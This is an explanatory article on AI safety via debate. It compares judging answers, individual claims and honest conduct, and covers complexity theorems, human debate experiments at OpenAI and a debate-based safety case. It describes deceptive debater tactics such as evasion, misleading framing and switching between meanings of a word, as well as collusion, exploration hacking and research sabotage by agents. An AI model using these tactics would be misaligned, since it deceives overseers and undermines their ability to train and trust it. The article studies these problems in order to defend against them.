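# Judging honesty versus judging correctness in AI debate

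## How an AI debate works and three things its judge can assess

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. Two systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, decides who won, and this verdict is the reward from which both systems learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that giving each system an incentive to expose its opponent's bad arguments would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

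The judge must be told whether to pick the debater whose final answer is right, rule on one disputed statement, or pick the debater who argues honestly. The same transcript can have a different winner under each instruction. Training reinforces whatever the winner did, so the instruction affects what kind of system results.

### Why a weaker judge supervises a stronger system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model. People score or rank the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more frequent. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, a model learns to sound truthful, which is easier than being truthful.

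Many of the tasks developers now want to hand over to AI are of this kind. An AI agent may carry out a whole data analysis from a loose description of the goal, and according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find its full output very difficult to judge directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to give a system accurate feedback during training when whoever gives it has limited skill and time.

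Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think that developers will naturally use a model of one generation to judge the next, and the judge will usually be the less capable of the two. A developer who already had a trustworthy judge as strong as the new system would have much less need for debate. Debate tries to make up for the judge's weakness by adding a second strong system as an adversary. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) frames it, the adversary brings out information that may help the judge decide whether an answer is correct. Without an adversary, the judge has to find the answer's flaws unaided.

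### From question to reward

An ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? This example comes from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, from which researchers at OpenAI took questions for debates between people.

The water level stays the same when the ice cube melts. *Floating Ice* (University of Illinois, 2007) explains that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Melting does not change the cube's weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The bubble adds volume but almost no weight, so it makes the cube ride higher. The trapped air's weight does not affect the level either, although a forum user, neorich, argued in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level* that this air must push the cube down slightly, so the level should drop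 when it escapes. The bubble makes the cube stick out of the water by one extra bubble's volume, and the surrounding air buoys up that extra volume with a force that cancels the weight of the trapped air, provided the trapped air is about as dense as the air in the room. The puzzle ignores the minute changes that occur because water shrinks or expands as the ice cools it, which *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (University of Illinois, 2007) describes.

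In the basic procedure, both debaters see the question, each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements. Suppose one says "same" and the other says "falls". The "falls" debater points out that the air escapes when the ice melts. Its opponent replies that the bubble had only made the cube float higher, so the volume lost in melting was above the waterline to begin with. If the "falls" debater disputes this, the judge has to decide whether something light for its size floats higher, which is a much smaller question than the original. A judge who knows no physics can settle it by thinking of an empty bottle and a full one. Irving and colleagues would let the exchange run until one debater believes no further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge then considers the whole transcript and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater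 gains what the other loses.

Experimenters vary nearly every part of this setup. They usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, though in an open debate one debater chooses which answer to defend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters wrote at the same time, for three turns each, and were told to stay within 100 words a turn. Michael and colleagues, who worked mainly with human debaters, allowed 750 characters a turn and let the judge question both sides and decide when to end the debate.

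A judge can also give a verdict as probabilities. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges gave a probability for each answer, and a debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of its answer's final probability. A debater whose answer ends at 80% scores about −0.32, and its opponent, at 20%, scores about −2.32. Under this rule, a debater scores much lower when it loses badly than when it loses narrowly.

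Those scores only ranked people on a leaderboard. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used verdicts to train a model, and their set-up illustrates the current method well. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem as the solver, then attacks it as the critic. A smaller model, which the researchers never update, judges the exchange eight times. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of solution and criticism that earned higher rewards.

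All this happens during training. Irving and colleagues note that once the model is in use, the debate can stop after the debaters state their answers, because a model that has learned which answers lose should open with one that would win. Some proposals continue the debates after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would also submit a deployed system's answers to debate and regularly retrain it on the verdicts. But in the basic version, the user gets a model with the habits that the verdicts rewarded and no opponent to challenge its answers, which is a large part of why the judge's instructions matter.

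*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy, the setup that experimenters usually compare with debate. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge questions the adviser, with no opponent. The adviser typically defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert sometimes tries to deceive.

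### Answers, claims and honesty

Irving and colleagues offer judges the sample instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." It conflates several things a judge might assess.

Answer correctness is whether the final answer a debater defends is right. In the ice cube example, "same" is correct and the other two answers are wrong, however well anyone argues for them. Experimenters have mostly asked judges to assess correctness, because they can score the judge against an answer key. Carro and colleagues asked which of two statements was correct. Kenton and colleagues had the judge rule on the solver's final answer, not its reasoning. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which option the question's author had marked as correct, and deliberately did not tell them to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible.

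Claim truth is whether a particular statement in the debate is true, for example that the bubble makes the cube float higher. Whether a statement is true doesn't determine whether the answer it supports is right.

A debater is sincere if it believes what it asserts, whether or not it is right. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes the same distinction between an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) explains that a model can knowingly say something false despite having accurate beliefs, and can also faithfully report beliefs that are mistaken.

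A judge cannot see whether a debater is sincere. Researchers can sometimes find out what a model takes to be true by examining its internal workings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" in cases where they cannot. The judge of a debate usually has only the transcript. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each debater also reasons in a private section that neither the judge nor the opponent reads.

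A transcript can show whether a debater's conduct is honest, that is, whether it lies, misleads or evades, so far as its words reveal this. A debater may contradict itself, ignore a direct question, or quote a sentence without the clause that reverses it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, stress that even when the verdict is correct and each report is accurate, debaters may remain free to choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater can therefore mislead while believing every sentence it says. It can also argue without misconduct for something it does not believe. In practice, telling a judge to reward "the honest debater" means telling it to reward honest conduct.

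Papers also often call a debater "honest" simply because it has the correct answer to defend. Michael and colleagues use the word this way, so their list of reasons why judges went wrong includes the seemingly contradictory entry "Honest debater lies". It covers cases in which the debater with the correct answer said something false and the opponent exposed it, which happened in 8% of the debates that judges got wrong. In at least one debate, such a debater lied on purpose, thinking this was the better tactic. Buhl and colleagues instead define honesty as outputting correct answers.

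In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object to equating honesty with defending the correct answer, arguing that lying requires disbelieving what one says. A system instructed to defend the right answer may not believe it, and one that sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the truth. "Honest role" is a safer name for the side with the correct answer, since it doesn't imply anything about what the debater believes.

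### Two debates about the ice cube

Four invented arguments, set against each other in pairs, show how far the criteria can diverge.

In the first debate, the "same" debater argues: "Ice and liquid water have the same density, so melting changes nothing." The answer is right, but the reason is false, and the debater knows that ice is less dense. Its opponent argues: "The level rises. Part of the cube stands above the surface, and melting adds that part to the water." The opponent is sincere but has overlooked that the ice shrinks as it melts, by just enough to fit the space that the submerged part of the cube filled.

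In the second debate, the "falls" debater argues: "The cube is bigger than the water it will melt into. Much of its bulk is air. When the ice melts, that air escapes." Each statement is true, but the debater knows that they suggest the wrong answer, because all the surplus bulk was above the waterline, and it doesn't mention this. The "same" debater gives the textbook explanation: "A floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and melting does not alter the weight." It believes that the level falls, and argues otherwise only because the experimenters assigned it that side.

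| What the judge rewards | First debate: "same" (knowingly false reason) against "rises" (sincere mistake) | Second debate: "same" (disbelieved by its speaker) against "falls" (true but misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | "Same" | "Same" |
| Claim truth | "Rises", if the disputed claim is that ice is as dense as water; "same", if it is that the melted top raises the level | "Falls", if the dispute is over any of its three supporting statements |
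| Sincerity, if the judge could see it | "Rises" | Neither |
| Honest conduct | "Rises", if the judge recognises the density claim as a lie | "Same", if the judge notices what "falls" left out |

A judge of answers picks the correct answer in both debates, but in the first this rewards a debater who lied. A judge of conduct who detects that lie rewards the wrong answer instead. A judge of claims reaches a verdict that depends on which claim is put up for decision. In the second debate, the opponent would do best to leave the three true statements undisputed and challenge the step from escaping air to a falling level, because the argument for "falls" relies on that step without stating it.

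These are single exchanges between debaters who argue poorly, and training is supposed to eliminate poor arguments. An opponent who knew some physics would attack the density claim, and "same" would learn to give the true reason because it serves it better. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, honesty wins under many different instructions, and the rows of the table should become more alike as the debaters improve. The rows need not become more alike if a dishonest debater can produce an argument too long for anyone to find its flaw.

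Advocates of judging conduct also have to show that judges can detect dishonesty. The "falls" argument contains no false supporting statement to catch, and a judge who punishes whatever looks slippery will sometimes punish a debater who is only being careful. Even an accurate verdict doesn't determine what the model learns. The "same" debater in the first debate is rewarded for a right answer and a lie together, so it may learn to give right answers, to lie, or both. Similarly, rewarding a debater for looking honest may make it honest or only make it better at appearing so.

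## The case for judging the final answer

People who ask an AI system a question usually want the right answer, and they care about the system's honesty mainly because it affects whether they can rely on that answer. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model which molecules might treat a new disease. If the model is unreliable and nobody knows why it gives its answers, the suggestions are of little use. A wrong suggestion would not help patients, whether it was a sincere mistake or a lie.

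Developers can also measure correctness. Kenton and colleagues had a reference answer for every mathematics problem, which they kept out of debate training and used only to check the verdicts. They could therefore see that a judge working without a critic failed, because the rewards kept rising while fewer of the solver's answers were right. Honest conduct has no comparable answer key, so the same failure in a judge of conduct would be much harder to notice.

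The weakness of this argument is that answer keys exist only for questions people can already settle, and developers want debate for questions they can't. Bowman would train judges extensively on questions with known answers and then give them much harder ones. Bowman calls it "a big open question" whether their skill would carry over.

Theorists define success in terms of correctness too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* models human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no to any question. A good debate procedure reaches the correct answer to a hard question while consulting the box only a few times.

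### Why skilled debaters should end up honest

In their sample instruction, Irving and colleagues ask judges to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing", which mixes correctness with other criteria. They also want judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, and to reward debaters who justify an admission of ignorance. But in their theoretical argument, the judge decides only whether a statement is true or false.

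"AI safety via debate" bases its argument on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical question, and the claim may be true in some settings and false in others. Where it is true, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. The other two hopes are that a model can get close to such an equilibrium by training against itself, and that it will end up about as capable as a model trained with no safety measures.

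Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice opens by proposing Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards him. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to decide which debater is honest. But a debater who hides a serious flaw in a destination can expect the opponent to reveal it, so the safest opening is a destination without one.

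Neither debater has to lie in this game, since both may choose the same answer. The zero-sum reward then gives each a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but saw that the two could collude by telling lies that sound consistent with each other, since nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against. This favors correctness as the standard, because it lets the developer keep the debaters opposed without first defining honesty.

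### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, to see how far debate might extend what a judge can decide. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

With no debaters, the program can answer only what it can work out for itself. Computer scientists call this class of problems P.

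Now suppose one debater can make one statement, and the question is whether an enormous sudoku has a solution. The program may be unable to find one in a reasonable time, but it can quickly check a completed grid from the debater. So the answer is yes if some statement *x* passes the check, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). Problems of this kind form the class NP. A single debater helps much less when the answer is no, because there may be no short proof that a solution doesn't exist.

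A second debater adds a second statement. Alice names a holiday destination, *x*, Bob names a rival, *y*, and the judge compares the two. Alice can be sure of winning only if some destination beats or equals every rival Bob could name: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". The judge compares only two destinations, but if Bob plays perfectly, Alice's win shows that no destination is better than hers, because Bob would have named it.

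Alice can answer Bob in a third statement, and Bob can reply in a fourth. Each extra statement extends debate to a further class of problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice who can't tell a good move from a bad one can still watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

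The theorem is that any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the correct answer. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from it that the judge's limits need not be the limits of the system. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies the right test without error, so it is not a result about people.

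### Counting primes one half at a time

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the prime numbers below some very large number. In a small version of the problem, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules, she must divide the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice must divide that one in turn.

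| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14 and 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have removed it. Correct counts for both halves would add up to the correct total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. That half can be split in the same way, and so on down to a single number. This round-by-round narrowing of a dispute is called recursion. Each round halves the range, so the work grows very slowly as the range gets larger. For all the numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of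 them, the judge needs only 100 rounds of simple addition and one check of whether a number is prime.

If Alice gives the true total and divides it truthfully, Bob has no false half to choose. If she divides the true total falsely, say as five and one, both halves are wrong and Bob can catch her in either. So although the question is only about the total, every false count along the way puts her at risk. This is the best case for expecting honesty to come with correctness, because the rules tie every statement closely to the answer.

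A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), reduces the judge's work further. In its procedure, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for that step, and the step's two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, or yes-or-no facts. The paper proves that, for essentially every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads only has to grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

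Few real questions divide into parts as neatly as a count of primes. Irving and colleagues point out that recursion also works for simulating a physical process step by step, but only if the process contains no randomness. If it does, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the overall outcome is wildly unlikely. The opponent may then have no single false step to name. They also doubt that debate always works for arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. It works perfectly when the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but historians and doctors rarely combine evidence that way.

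The judge may also fail. In the table, Bob wins because the judge knows how to factor 15. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about judges who already believe a debater's false opening statement. They suggest majority votes, training and better instructions as possible remedies, but concede that people may not be as competent as the theorem requires.

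### From debate training to a bounded error rate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

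Defining honesty as giving correct answers counts a sincere mistake as a failure of honesty, but it lets honesty be measured as a rate. The developer can then try to show that the agent is wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases, *ε*. The argument has four steps.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
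3. The error rate stays below *ε* once the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first step could fail through exploration hacking, in which the agent avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For example, an agent might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out but say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

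The case for judging answers depends mainly on the second step. Nobody has an answer key for new research, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. *M* would take far too much computation to run. A debate follows only one branch, but skilled debaters choose that branch by anticipating what would happen on the others. If this makes the debate's answers nearly the same as *M*'s, and *M*'s answers are mostly true, then the debate's answers are mostly true too.

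Both conditions are open to doubt. The debate's outcome will differ from *M*'s answer if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Buhl and colleagues hoped a new protocol would solve this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since described that protocol, which requires an assumption about the stability of the reasoning. In an interview Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Irving still saw no good solution to the problem. *M*'s own answers will be wrong where human judges share a bias. They may also be wrong where a debater uses one word in two senses on different branches, because a judge who sees only the ends of the branches would miss the switch.

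The fourth step is the reason an error rate can be enough. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many it would take to sabotage the research. If the agent took 2,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, the developers should expect about 20 bad ones. The case would hold only if sabotage required many more than that. The argument doesn't apply to settings where a single error could be disastrous.

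Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument as a whole is strong with present techniques, and experiments have so far tested only parts of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for instance, examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness on tasks with checkable answers. The second step of the argument depends on such a signal, but the paper doesn't test equilibrium or sabotage.

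The institute made honesty its first research target for several reasons. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous, and use it to research the rest of the alignment problem with less fear of sabotage. The institute's researchers also considered honesty more tractable than other goals, because it is fairly easy to define precisely and can sometimes be verified.

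These reasons apply to honesty in the ordinary sense at least as well as to correctness, and the UK AI Security Institute has since separated the two. Its *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes honesty as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The existing theorems for the new protocol show that a debater's claims are mostly correct at equilibrium. They guarantee nothing when a question has no perfect answer, so the debate could then produce any answer. Honesty is a weaker standard, but it might at least ensure that the system gives its real best guess. The institute's first attempt at defining honesty is, roughly, that no small checking program could tell the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A system that met this standard could still be wrong, but its errors would not be easy to detect.

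### Right answers for bad reasons

A judge of answers rewards the "same" debater in the first ice cube debate, although it lied about the density of ice.

Defenders of this standard can reply that bad reasoning is an unreliable way to get right answers. Over thousands of questions, a model that reasons well should earn more reward than one that reasons badly and sometimes gets lucky, so training should favour good reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. This works less well when the answer is easy to guess. With two options, a guess is right half the time. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver had to produce the answer to a competition-style mathematics problem, which is much harder to guess.

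A second reply is that the opponent will attack a bad reason, but under this standard the opponent has little to gain by doing so. Suppose a critic finds a real error in a solution whose final answer happens to be correct. A judge who follows instructions still sides with the solver, so the critic gets no reward. The critic is rewarded only if the judge concludes from the error that the answer is wrong too, and then training punishes a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic, one telling it to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and the other telling it to make the strongest case against every solution. Neither prompt changes which side an accurate judge should reward.

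Bad reasoning does the most damage when people will use the reasoning as well as the conclusion, as they do with a research paper. For such cases, Buhl and colleagues propose training a version of the model to check the agent's papers by debating questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" The developers would use a paper only if it passed every debate in a series. This makes the reasoning part of the answer, so a correct verdict has to take it into account. The proposal is a good reply to the objection about false reasons, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the debates might not catch a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading.

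### When neither debater has proved the answer

A judge who has to name a winner will tend to pick the better debater. That debater may have been clearer, cooperated more and answered every point without showing that its answer is right. Rewarding it teaches debaters to outperform their opponents, which they can do without establishing the truth.

Bowman proposes that the judge give a confident verdict only after receiving fully satisfactory reasons to believe an answer. Otherwise the judge should say 50–50, even if one side plainly argued better. This rule affects what the debaters learn, because their rewards depend on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in A, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. At 50–50, neither gains. A debater with the right answer therefore has to produce evidence the judge can check, such as a source to consult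 or a piece of code to run.

Bowman accepts that many debates would end without a decision, since the aim is for the confident verdicts to be right. The standard also protects the judge from false arguments that the opponent fails to rebut. At the talk, an audience member asked what would happen if both systems lacked the right theory, so that one made a plausible but false case and the other found no counterargument. Bowman replied that the judge must not rely on the opponent to raise every objection, and should verify the evidence and the logic directly. A successful case would often come close to a proof, which could make debates very long and expensive.

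Judges find the standard hard to meet. In the study by Michael and colleagues, which Bowman described in the talk, judges reached about 84% accuracy in the later stages, after months of practice, but still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Another member of the audience suggested that debaters at equilibrium would learn to hide their fallacies where people fail to look. Bowman expected that a small group of heavily trained judges could learn to avoid most such errors, but granted that the method would fail if some errors could not be trained away.

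Bowman's standard also conflicts with the part of the 2018 proposal that makes debate powerful. In the prime-counting game, an honest Alice never gives the judge a full proof that the total is right. The judge sees only one series of halvings, down to a single number, and trusts the total because Bob would have pursued a false half if there had been one. A judge who insisted on understanding why the answer is correct would have to stay at 50–50. Bowman concedes that the approach cannot handle questions whose simplest proof is too complex for any human judge, including those that require checking an exponential number of cases. Irving and colleagues designed their game for such questions, which require the judge to place some trust in the opponent.

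## The case for judging individual claims

A judge may be able to assess a single claim without being able to answer the whole question. For example, someone who could not mark a physics exam may still be able to say whether an empty bottle floats higher than a full one. The debaters argue about the whole question, but they narrow their dispute until it depends on one small point, and the judge rules only on that point.

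In the prime-counting game, the judge only had to notice that 15 is not prime. Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Filan in 2021 that in debates generally, one debater has a tree of claims in its head and the other looks for a branch that ends in a flaw.

This approach also gives a debater a reason to expose a false argument for a right answer, such as the lie about density in the first ice cube debate. However, the debater arguing for the wrong answer, "rises", then wins that debate. Advocates have to hope that over many debates, the side with the right answer learns to support it with claims the other side can't refute.

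### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They wanted rules that would reward experts for helpful answers even when the judge was not an expert.

Two people who understood the physics played the debaters. One defended the correct answer and argued honestly throughout, so in this case the honest role came with honest conduct. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. One question was the ice cube puzzle. The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often get wrong and that no single insight settles. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show what the toy does, but nobody on the team could explain why.

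The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They were looking for the systematic advantage that an honest debater has in theory, not just a small improvement over unaided judges. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes later experiments in which judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected attentive people who did not already know the subject.

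Free-text debates fell well short of the target, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The debater with the wrong answer could often avoid giving a clear answer to questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question to change the subject. Judges found it hard to remember which objections still needed a reply.

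Debaters on the wrong side also controlled the framing by dividing the problem up in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this framing seemed to do worse than one who built a case and made the opponent attack it. The team therefore wanted both debaters to write simultaneously, each building their own argument and criticising the other's.

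### Narrowing the debate to one objection

The team made the debate recursive to counter evasion. Each round begins with a claim and an objection to it. Both debaters support their side with two to four smaller claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether. Each then objects to the other's argument, either to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.

A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, which makes it part of the argument. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the debate reaches a set depth or no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection, and whoever wins this point wins the debate. The team also told judges to presume that one debater was completely honest, so the verdict depends partly on the debaters' conduct.

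Under these rules, a debater can no longer ignore an awkward point and must either concede it or stake the debate on it. To test the rules under bad conditions, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

If the debater who picks the path is chosen at random, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. Barnes and Christiano would therefore require a debater who wants another round to go deeper to give up a small part of its score. The debate ends when neither debater is willing to do so.

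### Cross-examination

Short statements make it easy to shift the meaning of a word. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement of ice and air increased, and it stays the same. The debater could switch to whichever meaning protected the part under attack. Judges cannot simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so few characters.

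Cross-examination stops a debater from switching between meanings. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with another debate about primes. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the debater claims five primes and the correct count is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose it reaches five by counting three primes from 0 to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if that range includes 5, but then 5 has been counted twice.

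| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | The false step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is in the range | 5 and 7 | Adding three and two counts 5 twice |
| 5 is not in the range | 7 | The claim that the range holds two primes |

The dishonest debater can say that 5 was in the range if the opponent attacks the count, and that it was not if the opponent attacks the addition.

The honest debater therefore questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which meaning will be convenient. In the example, it replies that the range covers numbers above 5, up to and including 10. The honest debater can then dispute the count and win, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater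 can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow perhaps ten attempts at a question, and the judge sees only the exchange the questioner chooses to quote.

A copy may also refuse to commit, saying that a claim is neither quite true nor quite false. The honest debater can quote this reply if the opponent later relies on the claim.

Developers can save copies of an AI model but not of a person, so the team suggested letting human debaters rewind the debate after an unexpected answer, or having a teammate who missed the later rounds answer instead. Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but the team reported no accuracy rate for the full rules and thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat them. Cross-examination also complicates the theory, because a debater now gains by coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable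 to its opponent, and a game with these incentives may have no equilibrium.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also widens the range of problems that debate can solve. Irving and colleagues' game cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Its transcripts are short enough for the judge to read, so a computer with memory for about one transcript could work through every possible debate, one after another, and find the winner.

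A computation of 2ⁿ steps may hold so much data in memory that a full description of a single step would not fit in the transcript. In the prime-counting game, the opponent could find the error in a false result by repeatedly disputing half of the range. But if the dishonest debater claims a false result for this computation, it can give only a vague description of the memory at the halfway point. Whichever half the opponent disputes, the dishonest debater then interprets the description so that the disputed half works.

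With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any single bit, such as the fortieth bit in memory at step 1,000. The copy cannot adapt its answer to a dispute it has not seen. If it answers consistently, its answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody writes it down. A record that ends in a false result must contain a false step. The proof assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer, so the honest debater can find this step and direct the dispute to it. The judge can check the step because it involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater later changes one of them, the honest debater can show the judge what the copy said.

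This raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. In the earlier sudoku example, one debater wrote out the completed grid for the judge. With cross-examination, the grid can be too large for anyone to write out, as long as the debater answers questions about its cells consistently.

Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters must also work in polynomial time, obfuscated arguments mean the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for one debater to write out in full.

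### Which answer is better?

Barnes and Christiano stopped asking judges whether a claim was true because, for some claims, neither "true" nor "false" seems right. They use the stock example "the king of France is bald", which has this problem because France has no king. In the revised rules, each debater divides its case into smaller questions and answers them, the opponent can propose different answers, and the judge says which answer is better.

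It is often easier to judge which of two answers is better than whether one is true. "Ice is 10% less dense than water" is strictly false, because the figure is closer to 8%, but it is clearly a better answer than "Ice is as dense as water". However, a judge who is asked which answer is better has more room to reward the more skilful debater.

The rules also had to cover true claims that suggest a false conclusion, as in the second ice cube debate. Recursion works badly there if the opponent has to dispute one of the three true statements. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The opponent can choose this question for the next round and dispute the unstated inference from escaping air to a falling level.

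This repair makes the judge's job harder, because the judge may now have to assess an inference instead of a fact. The debaters can also divide the inference into smaller questions, but if they stop too early, the judge must again weigh a whole argument.

### Claims with probabilities

Honest debaters are often unsure. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge checks the claim and rewards whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training on wins and losses would therefore teach both debaters to exaggerate their confidence.

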